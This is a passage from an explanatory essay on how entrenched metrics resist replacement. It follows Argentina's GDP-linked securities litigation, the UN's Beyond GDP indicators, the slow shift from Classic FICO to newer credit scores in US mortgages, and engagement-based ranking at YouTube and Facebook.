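Those prices were 18 years old by 2011, when the International Monetary Fund (IMF) told Argentina to move its base year to 2004. The IMF thought the old method overstated GDP, and in February 2013 it censured Argentina for missing its deadlines. INDEC, the national statistics office, published the first rebased figures on 27 March 2014. They put growth in 2013 at 3.0%, just below the benchmark of 3.22%, and Argentina paid the holders nothing for that year. INDEC's monthly indicator, still on the old base, had shown growth of about 4.9%.

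The contract's authors had expected a rebasing and included a clause for adjusting the benchmarks. Argentina read it as a single adjustment, which would multiply the whole table by one ratio. Four investors who sued in London in 2019 read it as an annual adjustment, which would multiply each year's benchmark by that year's GDP on the new base divided by the same year's GDP on the old base. Invented figures show how much depended on this:

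| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, old base | 100 | 105 | 5.0% |
| GDP, new base | 120 | 123.6 | 3.0% |
| Benchmark in the contract, old base | 90 | 92.9 | 3.2% |
| Benchmark after a single adjustment | 108 | 111.5 | 3.2% |
| Benchmark after annual adjustments | 108 | 109.4 | 1.3% |

GDP on the new base is above the benchmark in both years under either reading, so payment depends on the growth test. With a single adjustment, growth of 3.0% falls short of the required 3.2%, and the holders get nothing. With annual adjustments, the required growth is only 1.3%, so Argentina has to pay.

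The annual method always gives the same result as the old series would have. If *B* is the benchmark in old prices, *O* is GDP on the old base and *N* is GDP on the new base, then *N* is greater than *B* × *N*/*O* exactly when *O* is greater than *B*. The same cancellation works for growth rates. The investors' reading thus kept the old definition in force for these securities after INDEC had dropped it. INDEC's old series stopped at 2012, so the expert witnesses had to argue about how to convert later figures into 1993 prices.

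Argentina objected that an outdated base year would tie payments to a less accurate measure of the economy. Economists on both sides agreed that an up-to-date base suits such securities better, but in April 2023 Picken still accepted the investors' reading of the clause. The judgment was for about €1.33 billion, with interest from 15 December 2014, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Judgment against the Republic of Argentina for EUR 1.330 billion* (2023). Picken chose not to decide the investors' other claim, that Argentina had produced the 2014 figures in bad faith. The IMF's pressure shows good statistical reasons to rebase, though it doesn't settle whether INDEC did the work honestly.

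The Court of Appeal dismissed Argentina's appeal on 12 June 2024. 39 Essex Chambers' *Court of Appeal rules on construction of securities* (2024) explains that the court would have rewritten the clause only if the investors' reading had been absurd or irrational, and that Argentina's economic arguments fell far short of showing this. The bill was by then €1.56 billion, according to a Reuters report in Stabroek News, *Argentina loses appeal to overturn $1.7 bln bill in UK securities case* (2024).

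*Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente* (Maza, 2026) reports that the judgment is now final and that other holders have brought new claims. Argentina still had not paid in July 2026. Its economy minister called the case a legal problem, but the analyst Sebastián Maril replied that a judgment nobody can appeal is a debt, and that the IMF now treats it as one (*Sebastián Maril*, Noticias y Protagonistas, 2026).

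Holders of British index-linked gilts will have to accept the RPI's new formula, but the terms of Argentina's securities tied the benchmark to a particular base year and included a method for converting it to another.

### Attempts to displace GDP

Economists have offered alternatives to GDP for more than fifty years. Bizikova and colleagues list several, starting with William Nordhaus and James Tobin's 1972 Measure of Economic Welfare, which added estimates for leisure and unpaid work. Herman Daly and John Cobb's index subtracted the loss of natural resources and accounted for income distribution. The UN's Human Development Index has combined income with health and education since 1990, and Bhutan has a Gross National Happiness Index.

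None of these alternatives replaced GDP in the rules described above. *Building consensus on societal wellbeing* (2025) puts the number of proposed alternatives at several hundred and argues that disagreement among their supporters has helped GDP keep its position. A finance ministry gains little from using an index that its lenders and neighbours ignore, much as a typist gains little from learning a keyboard layout that offices don't have. Some proposals also met political resistance. In 1994 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis published its first accounts of mineral depletion, and Congress told the bureau to stop the work until outside experts had reviewed it.

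The current attempt has more political backing. In 2024 UN member states agreed in the Pact for the Future to seek a limited set of indicators that "complement and go beyond" GDP. The UN Secretary-General appointed 14 experts in May 2025, and they presented their final report on 7 May 2026. It proposes 31 indicators:

- five for peace, human rights and respect for the planet, such as conflict deaths and greenhouse gas emissions;
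- 14 for current well-being, such as healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction and loneliness;
- six for equity and inclusion, such as the share of wealth held by the richest 1%;
- six for sustainability and resilience, such as trust in other people and stocks of environmental assets.

Two of the early omissions thus appear as separate figures. Time spent on unpaid domestic and care work is one of the well-being indicators, and natural resources are among the environmental assets. Nearly half of the 31 indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, so many countries already collect the data. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 to its own statistics, according to the United Nations (2026). But several of the indicators typically appear two to four years late, whereas GDP comes out every quarter, so a finance minister in a sudden recession would still have to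 look at GDP.

The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP could not agree on a single headline number. It discussed household income adjusted for inequality, which countries could calculate from existing data, and a broader index that would also lower a country's score for poor health or a poor environment. People it consulted had warned that too much complexity could strengthen GDP as the default. Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed reactions to the group's report and found the same division among commentators. Some think only another single number can compete with GDP, while others think a single number would repeat the original mistake. *Progressing Beyond GDP towards a Multidimensional Living Standards Index (MLSI)* (Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a headline measure meant to "dethrone" GDP.

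Governments are now discussing the proposals in talks that Spain and Guyana opened in May. An online consultation in July drew more than 200 participants from outside government. According to a paper that Spain circulated on 4 September, after more than 160 written submissions, opinion was still split between having no headline number, a few, or a single index. The UN held two online information sessions on 21 and 22 October, and on 10 November it announced that the talks were resuming under Spain and Malaysia. The roadmap begins with thematic discussions and leads to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. A resolution could make the indicators more widely known, but it could not by itself amend the Maastricht limits or a bond contract.

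### Why the UN group would keep GDP

The expert group was asked to find indicators that complement GDP, not replace it. It also saw good reasons to keep the measure. The United Nations press release on the group's report, *Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026), calls GDP "an essential measure of economic output". Governments use GDP to identify recessions and set budgets, and central banks use it when setting interest rates.

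A broader measure could serve some of these purposes less well than GDP. Suppose that in a recession many people lose their jobs and spend more time cooking and looking after children at home. An index that gave this work a market value would fall by less than GDP, just when the government most needs to see how far employment and tax revenue have fallen. Lenders also learn more from comparing a government's debt with output than with well-being, because the government pays interest out of taxes and can't tax unpaid care or clean air.

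A single index also needs weights, so someone has to decide how much extra income would make up for a year of life expectancy. The expert group concedes that different assumptions can produce markedly different rankings. With separate indicators, readers can see when health has improved while the environment has got worse, and judge the trade-off themselves.

These arguments support GDP only as a measure of output, and even then it misses much of the value of free digital services. How much a country can borrow depends largely on its output, but output per person is a poor guide to how badly a small island needs help after a hurricane. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Multidimensional Vulnerability Index, designed with small island states in mind, as a fairer basis for allocating development finance. Governments have since invited development banks to consider using it, but the banks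 are free to keep their current criteria.

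## Credit scores in the American mortgage market

American mortgage lenders judge borrowers partly by the FICO score, which is named after a private company, Fair, Isaac and Company. In 1989 the company launched a version that any type of lender could use, and from the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made it the default for mortgages. Their regulator started looking for a replacement in 2014. Unlike anyone in the keyboard market, it had the power to order a change, but many other organisations had built the old score into their own systems. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not accept a rival until 2026, when they began taking VantageScore 4.0, which belongs to the three national credit bureaus.

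### What the score predicts

A FICO score ranks people by their chance of having credit trouble, anything from one missed payment to bankruptcy, in the next two years. FICO's software calculates it from a credit report, a bureau's record of a person's debts and payments. The bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) license the software and sell the scores to lenders. The inputs include the types of credit a person uses and how much they owe, but not their income or assets, as Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008) explain in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800.

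The score's two-year horizon is short for a mortgage that may last 30 years. In 1993 Freddie Mac researchers found that the score's predictive power dropped by about 25% over three to five years. It was still useful, and a lender could pass it on to an investor who would never meet the borrower.

In its 1995 letter, Freddie Mac recommended the score and told lenders to treat a result below 620 as a strong sign that the applicant was not willing enough to repay, unless there were extenuating circumstances. Fannie Mae issued similar guidance in 1997, according to Bubb and Kaufman. The 620 cutoff then spread to subprime lending, which served riskier borrowers at higher cost. Keys and colleagues found it in nearly all the guidelines they checked from several leading subprime lenders, although investment banks and hedge funds were by then the main buyers of such loans. FICO has since released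 newer scores, but mortgage lenders kept the old one, now called Classic FICO.

### One loan from application to investor

Suppose a couple with a 10% down payment wants to borrow $300,000. The lender orders a "tri-merge" report, which combines the files of all three bureaus and gives a score from each. One partner has scores of 688, 701 and 715, and the other has 640, 652 and 661. Under the method in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative Partner Playbook* (2026), the lender takes each person's middle score, 701 and 652, and uses the lower one, 652, for the loan.

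That score may decide whether the couple is eligible at all, since individual lenders and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) can still set minimums.

The lender then runs the application through underwriting software, which separately assesses the risk using the credit report. Both companies' programs already use rent payments and changes in a borrower's balances over time, when the data exist. A newer score that uses the same information may therefore change few underwriting decisions.

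It can change the price much more. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge fees called loan-level price adjustments, based on credit score band and loan-to-value ratio (the loan divided by the home's value). Moving to a better band might save half a percentage point, according to a lender's executive quoted in Once's *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately* (2026). On this couple's loan, that would be $1,500.

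Because their down payment is below 20%, the couple also needs private mortgage insurance, which covers part of the loss if they default. Insurers use credit scores to set premiums, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac use the scores in their rules on how much capital an insurer must hold.

Finally, the lender delivers the loan with a data file containing the score. Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac pools the loan with others into a security and guarantees investors against default. Those investors still use the score to help predict which borrowers will refinance and repay early. Other investors take on some of the default risk through separate securities and use the score to estimate their losses. Someone has to rebuild or recheck each of these systems and models before a new score can fully replace the old one.

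### Lending on either side of 620

The 620 line let economists measure how much a cut-off changes lenders' behaviour. A person who scores 619 is almost the same risk as one who scores 620, and about the same number of Americans have each score. If lenders treated the two groups alike, they would get similar numbers of loans and default at similar rates.

Keys and colleagues examined more than a million subprime home-purchase loans made from 2001 to 2006, all of which lenders had securitized (sold into pools that backed securities). The study concentrated on low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave no information about their income. On average, there were about 110% more of these loans just above a credit score of 620 than just below it. The default rate within two years was also 10–25% higher for loans just above 620, a difference of about 0.5 to 1 percentage point on an average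 default rate of roughly 5%. Interest rates and loan-to-value ratios were almost the same on both sides, so the terms of the loans can't explain the difference.

Keys and colleagues' explanation was that investors preferred loans with scores above 620. A lender that expected to sell a loan had little reason to check things investors would never see, such as how secure the borrower's job was. Loans with full documentation fit this explanation. Their number jumped at a score of 600, but their default rate didn't, presumably because the lender had less left to find out.

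Bubb and Kaufman agree that lenders checked less carefully above 620, but argue that the lenders were following guidance from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and would have done the same with loans they kept. Their explanation relies on the fixed cost of a detailed review. Suppose a default costs the lender $50,000, and a review costs $1,000 and catches one in five of the applicants who would default. The review pays for itself only if the risk of default is above 10%, because 10% × 1/5 × $50,000 = $1,000. The lender reviews applicants with a risk of 10.1% and turns away those it catches, and about 8.2% of the rest default. It approves applicants with a risk of 9.9% without a review, and 9.9% of them default. Borrowers with slightly better scores therefore default more often, even if the lender never sells a loan.

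To choose between the explanations, researchers need to know whether loans above 620 were more likely to be sold. Keys and colleagues had shown that the number of sold loans jumped, but that number depends on two probabilities:

P(applicant gets a loan that is later sold) = P(applicant gets a loan) × P(loan is sold, given that it was made)

Suppose 1,000 people apply at each score, and lenders approve 300 at 619 and 600 at 620. If lenders sell 80% of the loans in both groups, the number of sold loans doubles from 240 to 480, although the chance of selling each loan is the same at both scores.

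Bubb and Kaufman used data that included the loans lenders kept. Among loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate rose by 3.3 percentage points at a credit score of 620, from a base of 23.2%, while the share that lenders sold fell by 0.6 points. Among larger loans, which private investors bought, 1,530 went to borrowers with a score of 619 and 3,238 to borrowers with a score of 620, but the share sold rose by only 2 points, from about 81%. Lenders also kept using the cut-off in 2008 and 2009, after the private market for mortgage securities had shut down.

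Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, used data on both sold and bank-held loans and still found that securitization had affected screening of low-documentation subprime loans, partly through how quickly lenders could sell them. They had objected to Bubb and Kaufman's pooling of loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with loans sold to private investors, arguing that these were separate markets. Bubb and Kaufman replied that at least 18% of the smaller loans in their sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times.

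The results for large loans and for 2008–2009 make it unlikely that investors' preferences alone created the cut-off, although the ease of selling loans may have made some subprime lenders even laxer. Both sides agree that lenders behaved very differently just above and just below the cut-off, even though the underlying risk barely changed there.

Reliance on scores also made them less accurate. Rajan, Seru and Vig studied securitized subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006 in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*. As securitization increased, interest rates depended increasingly on scores and other easily recorded facts. A statistical model fitted to the earlier loans predicted too few defaults among the later ones, especially for borrowers with low scores or little documentation. The likely reason is that lenders had stopped making the other checks that used to accompany a score,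 so the same score now meant a higher risk. This is close to Goodhart's original point, since the relationship between scores and defaults broke down without any borrower gaming the score.

### Why thin files make scores noisier

*How Costly Is Noise?* (Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson, 2021) found that credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income applicants. The main cause was thin credit files, which contain few accounts or short histories, and a poorly fitted formula mattered much less.

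An imprecise credit score can keep safe borrowers from getting loans even if it is right on average. Suppose one group of applicants has long credit histories and another has thin files. In each group, half the people have a 2% risk of default and half have an 18% risk, for an average of 10%. A lender approves anyone with an estimated risk below 5%. In the group with long histories, the score identifies the safer half, who get loans. In the group with thin files, the score can only sort people into estimated risks of 8% and 12%, so the lender rejects them all, including the half who would have qualified with a more precise score.

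Blattner and Nelson estimated that making scores equally precise for all groups would cut the disparity in mortgage approvals by about half. Recalculating scores from the same thin files would do little to close the gap in precision. Extra data could help. Both new scores use rent payments, but only those reported to a bureau. Rejection can also keep a file thin, because the applicant loses the chance to build a record of mortgage payments.

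### Testing a new score on loans the old one chose

To compare two scores, analysts need to know which borrowers repaid. They can observe this only for people who received loans, and the old score helped decide who received them. In the invented example below, the old and new scores are equally good. Each score rates applicants high or low, and each row has 1,000 applicants. The lender approves only applicants with a high old score.

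| Old score | New score | Default rate if everyone got a loan | Default rate the lender observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 2% | 2% |
| High | Low | 6% | 6% |
| Low | High | 6% | None |
| Low | Low | 18% | None |

Among the lender's loans, a low new score triples the risk of default, while the old score appears useless because every borrower has a high one. A test on these loans would therefore overstate the new score's advantage. It would also miss the best argument for switching, that the lender used the old score to reject people who would have repaid. Applicants with a low old score and a high new one were as safe as some of the borrowers the lender accepted, but the lender has no repayment records for them.

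Real lenders do approve some applicants with low scores, usually because of other strengths, such as large savings. These borrowers default less often than rejected applicants with the same scores would have, so again the old score looks worse than it is. Analysts can look at how rejected applicants repaid other debts, such as car loans, but people may treat a car loan differently from a mortgage. A lender could also approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. That would give better evidence, but the lender would have to pay for the extra defaults.

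Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published historical scores under the new models for tens of millions of loans they had already bought. Investors and insurers can compare these scores with what happened to each loan. The July 2026 release covers loans acquired from April 2013 to September 2025. It includes only borrowers whom lenders had approved under the old system. It also starts after the housing crash of 2007–2009, so it can't be used to test how well the new scores would separate good loans from bad ones in a similar crash.

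Some of the other evidence comes from companies with a stake in the results. *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (Glowacki and Huff, 2026), which FICO commissioned, found FICO's newer model, FICO 10T, more predictive than VantageScore 4.0 on every measure and for every type of mortgage it examined. VantageScore advertises that its model uses 400% more data than older scores, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac consider both models more predictive than Classic FICO.

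### The slow replacement of Classic FICO

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and now operates as U.S. Federal Housing, began the effort in 2014. The Credit Score Competition Act of 2018 required it to create a process for validating new scores. In October 2022 the agency approved FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. Both use "trended" data, which show how a borrower's balances have changed over time, whereas Classic FICO uses a snapshot. Under the 2022 plan, lenders would have to supply both new scores with every loan, as the ABA Banking Journal reported, but would need reports from only two bureaus.

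The first target date was early 2024. FHFA moved it to the end of 2025 after objections from the industry and members of Congress, according to HousingWire's *2025 Housing Market Forecast*. In January 2025, FHFA dropped that date in response to industry feedback and did not set another, according to Freddie Mac's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* (2026).

Part of the delay was over historical data. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published the VantageScore data in July 2024, but did not agree terms with FICO for publishing the FICO 10T data until December 2025. FICO had mixed incentives because it sold both the existing default and a proposed replacement, though this doesn't show that FICO caused the delay.

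On 8 July 2025 FHFA announced that lenders could use either VantageScore 4.0 or Classic FICO, and it kept the three-bureau report. Its earlier plan would have required every lender to convert at the same time and pay for two new scores. Now a lender could switch while its competitors stayed with FICO. It could still sell its loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whereas a typist who changes keyboards alone may struggle to find a suitable machine.

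The companies announced a limited rollout on 22 April 2026, initially for 21 approved lenders, according to MBA Newslink's *FHFA, HUD Announce Next Steps for VantageScore 4.0, FICO 10T Adoption*. They released the FICO 10T historical data on 1 July. On 4 September, FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, opened VantageScore to all lenders. By then, 50 lenders were delivering loans with it. FICO's shares fell by about 20% in early trading on the day of Pulte's decision.

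Lenders have adopted VantageScore quickly since then, although the figures need careful reading. Fannie Mae reported that 37% of conventional applications created in its software in September included a VantageScore, as Bolivar (2026) notes in *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore*. An application can include both a FICO score and a VantageScore, so lenders did not necessarily use VantageScore to price 37% of loans. VantageScore put its share of securitized mortgages at 5% in September and more than 20% in October, according to Rodriguez's *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (2026). The September figure is hard to reconcile with the share of more than 9% reported for May to August, when only approved lenders could use the score.

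FICO 10T is further behind. On 24 November FHFA set out a tentative timetable, with a pilot in December 2027 and a limited rollout in April 2028. General acceptance would follow in September 2028, when Classic FICO would retire, according to *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* (Baynes, 2026). If FHFA keeps to these dates, the replacement will have taken 14 years. *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) lists the work still under way on underwriting software, delivery systems, pricing and the rules for mortgage insurers. The FHA plans to accept both new scores from 1 January 2027.

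Scoring companies release models faster than this process can approve them. VantageScore had launched version 5.0 by late July 2026 (Finkelstein, 2026, *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T*), more than a month before most lenders could use version 4.0 for loans they sold to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac.

### Competition and its risks

Lenders want competition mainly because of cost. Pulte claims that FICO has raised its price per score by 1,800% since 2020, and in January 2026 brokers reported paying more than $200 for a three-bureau report. The Mortgage Bankers Association wants FHFA to require only one score for borrowers who score 700 or more. The Community Home Lenders of America, which mostly represents small and midsized lenders, supports competition but asked for a phased change that would give its members data and time to prepare. The Consumer Data Industry Association,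 the trade group for the credit bureaus that sell three-bureau reports, calls those reports critical to the safety of the mortgage industry.

FICO calls itself the only independent supplier, because the bureaus that own VantageScore also sell the underlying data. It claims lenders using FICO 10T could approve 5% more mortgages without taking on extra risk. VantageScore claims that its model can score about 33 million more adults than Classic FICO or FICO 10T, and that nearly 5 million of them are ready for a mortgage. Existing mortgage data isn't enough to fully test either claim, because many of the people concerned never got a mortgage.

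Some borrowers are already saving money. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, said that people with a FICO score of 642 had received a VantageScore of 708, which put them in a cheaper pricing band. Rocket Mortgage reported average savings of $1,600 at closing, not counting borrowers who saved nothing.

Part of the saving comes from a change in the price grid. Until October 2026, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a borrower's VantageScore before looking up the fee. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac then put both scores on the same grid and dropped the deduction. This made switching easier, but if the deduction correctly reflected a difference between the scales, the companies now charge some borrowers less for the same risk.

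Lenders can also choose the score separately for each loan. Suppose each score is equally likely to be 20 points too high or 20 points too low, and the errors are unrelated. Neither score is biased, but a lender that always picks the higher one will use a score that is 20 points too high three times out of four, and the average overstatement will be 10 points. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, or the investors who share their default risk, would bear the cost. The 2022 plan would have made this easier to detect, because every loan would have come with both new scores. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac promise "appropriate risk mitigants" in their playbook but don't specify them.

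Ali Ault, a loan originator quoted by Once, said that people with long credit files, herself included, would score lower on VantageScore than on Classic FICO. Their lenders can still choose Classic FICO, but only until it is retired.

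## Engagement metrics in recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which posts or videos each user sees, and in what order. Large platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and X rank mainly by predicted engagement, which includes clicks, likes, comments and time spent watching. A platform can change its own ranking formula without outside agreement, whereas replacing the FICO score requires lenders, insurers and investors to rebuild their systems. YouTube and Facebook have each changed theirs several times. They have been slower to change the test that a new formula must pass before launch, which is largely whether people keep using the platform as much as before.

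### How a recommender ranks posts

For each post it might show, the system estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. With two actions, the sum is:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment)

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a weighted sum like this as the typical core of a ranking algorithm, though the full algorithm often has hundreds more terms. The paper came out of a one-day workshop for academics and staff from seven platforms, so some of its evidence comes from staff describing their companies' unpublished experiments.

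Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For a post attacking a local politician, the chances are 5% and 4%. A like has a weight of 1.

| Weight of a comment | Score of the photo | Score of the political post | Post shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22 | 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13 | Photo |
| 30 | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.05 + 1.20 = 1.25 | Political post |

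The order reverses once a comment's weight exceeds 5. The user's tastes and the predictions are the same in both rows.

"Maximising engagement" can mean several things, because a platform can use a metric as a goal at four levels:

- in the ranking formula, as a predicted action with a weight;
- in a launch test, usually one or two weeks long, which helps decide whether a change goes ahead;
- in a team's target over six to 12 months, which the company checks against a holdout group of users who never received the team's changes;
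- in a company-wide goal, such as the number of daily users.

A company can rewrite the formula completely and leave the other three as they were.

### YouTube's move from views to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's search results and suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks. Many uploaders learned to win clicks with misleading thumbnails, an example of Goodhart's law. YouTube then began to favour videos that increased the total time a viewer spent watching, including later videos in the same visit. According to YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, people clicked less and watch time rose immediately. Cunningham and colleagues add that retention, meaning how many people keep coming back, rose in the long run.

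Watch time quickly displaced views. YouTube controlled both the recommender and the statistics that creators saw, and it promised them watch-time figures as detailed as their view counts. Creators were the people most likely to object, but they also stood to gain, because more watching meant more advertising revenue for them and for YouTube.

Later changes were harder to define. Bergen and Shaw (2019) reported in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* that critics inside and outside the company said watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. In 2016 YouTube changed its recommendations to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2019 it had two more internal metrics, both still measures of time. One was total time on the site, including time spent reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was supposed to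 pick out videos that did more than hold people's attention, but YouTube had not settled how to calculate it. The company would not say whether it had dropped the original watch-time metric.

Viewer feedback is a weak guide to quality as YouTube defines it, because most people who rate a video chose to watch it. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, pointed to a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes.

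### Facebook's interaction weights

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly exchanges between friends and family. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal documents, that the company scored these interactions in points: one for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a substantial comment. In the example above, a weight of 30 puts the political post ahead of the holiday photo.

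Facebook's own tests found little benefit to users. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison with a holdout group, in which the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people that year found no difference in general well-being after six months.

Facebook later changed the weights. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that an angry reaction, once worth five likes, had had a weight of zero since September 2020. After that change, users saw less misinformation and were no less active. In 2021 Facebook also stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote posts about political and social issues.

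Another proposed change did reduce use of the platform. Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts with very high reach were more likely than average to be called bad. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that staff had trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world and tested a version of the feed that demoted them. People saw fewer such posts but opened Facebook less often. The company then tried a weaker demotion, which did not reduce visits, and approved that one.

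Facebook dropped the weight on anger when doing so did not reduce activity, and softened a demotion that did. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but in both the company changed the formula while still checking the result against how much people used the site.

### What keeps the test in place

Platforms favour engagement in experiments partly because it is easy to measure. A platform logs every click from every user, but only a small fraction of users answer surveys. Cunningham and colleagues also report that ranking changes typically shift broad survey measures, such as well-being, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a company needs about 6,300 survey answers in each group to detect a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 to detect a shift of 0.01. According to one Facebook document, measures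 of users' sentiment were "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". A team with a two-week test and a launch date will therefore tend to rely on clicks and visits.

Staff targets also make engagement metrics hard to revise. Bergen and Shaw found that YouTube used its corporate metrics as goals for most business and technical decisions, including how it paid staff. An engineer whose team has promised more daily users by December has a personal reason to prefer a formula that increases that number.

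Advertising also gives YouTube as a whole a reason to keep using watch time. The company earns most of its revenue from ads, and it can show more of them when more people watch for longer. Switching to a vaguer measure of quality could slow the growth of its ad business, and advertisers would have to trust a number that YouTube itself had trouble defining. But advertisers have sometimes pressed YouTube to consider more than watch time. A boycott that began in March 2017 led it to remove ads from videos that it considered questionable.

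Some creators lost millions of dollars in ad sales as a result, and complained that YouTube had also punished harmless videos. Creators arrange their work around the current metric, or what they believe it to be. After the 2012 change, some shortened their videos and others lengthened them, and YouTube had to explain that neither would reliably help. Each revision makes some of this work worthless, so creators have reason to resist the next one.

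None of these pressures commits a platform to engagement metrics as firmly as the terms of an index-linked bond commit a government to an index. Most platforms give substantial weight to measures of quality, even when doing so lowers engagement in the short run. According to Cunningham and colleagues, their motives include ethical concerns and the need to keep advertisers, regulators and app stores satisfied.

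### Whether engagement tracks what people value

Platforms defend engagement metrics by saying that people engage with what they value. YouTube argued in 2012 that when viewers watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found."

Tests of chronological feeds give this some support. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a feed with the newest posts first. Over the next three months those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Twitter has kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources was 70% higher on Facebook's chronological feed than on its usual one, but the usual feed also used measures of quality, so the difference can't be attributed to engagement ranking alone.

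Time spent is still ambiguous evidence, because people also keep scrolling out of habit. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) therefore asked users directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from.

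On average, participants wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). After reading them, participants felt worse about those opponents.

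The defence therefore holds weakly for tweets in general and fails for political ones. These findings may not generalise, because the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and rating 20 tweets in a survey isn't much like scrolling through a feed.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each participant from the ten tweets they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Using stated preferences would thus correct one fault and might make another worse, a problem that also arises when developers train AI models on users' approval. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and readers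 did not see more from their own side. But the feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm, whereas a platform could choose from far more.

### Quality signals and the time horizon

Surveys can give a platform information that clicks can't, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used them in ranking. A platform asks a random sample of users a question about a post, such as whether it was worth their time, then trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform reported that the correlation between predicted and actual answers was usually about 0.2, so the predictions explain only about 4% of the variation. Weak predictions can still help when a platform applies them to billions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to rank political posts,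 and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Platforms also use quality scores, which rate a post without regard to who is looking at it. Cunningham and colleagues give two examples in which the effect on engagement changed direction over time. YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy or sensational. After three weeks people were watching 0.5% less, but by three months they were watching more than a comparison group whose recommendations had stayed the same. Facebook stopped using some quality scores, including its penalty for clickbait, in the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

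An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that users spend 30 minutes a day on a feed full of clickbait, and 5% of them leave each month. On a cleaner feed they spend 29 minutes a day, but only 4% leave. Counting those who have left as zero, the averages per original user are:

| | Feed with clickbait | Cleaner feed |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30.0 minutes | 29.0 minutes |
| After 1 month | 28.5 | 27.8 |
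| After 4 months | 24.4 | 24.6 |
| After 12 months | 16.2 | 17.8 |

A company would reject the cleaner feed after a two-week launch test but choose it after a one-year test. Part of the conflict between engagement and quality therefore depends on how long the company waits before judging. The Facebook test that demoted posts rated bad for the world may have been an example, but a short test can't show whether the lost visits would have come back.

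The public evidence for this recovery is thin, consisting mainly of these two cases, one described by a YouTube executive and the other known from internal Facebook material. For surveys, several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their prediction models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Longer tests also reveal only faults that eventually drive users away. If a feed makes people think worse of their neighbours but keeps them coming back, a retention test won't detect the problem, however long it runs.

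### Field experiments with other rankings

Outside researchers can now test rankings without a platform's permission by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that rearranges the feed before it appears on screen. In 2025 Piccardi and colleagues used one on X to move hostile political posts lower in the feed for ten days. Participants' feelings towards the opposing party became about 2 points warmer on a 100-point scale.

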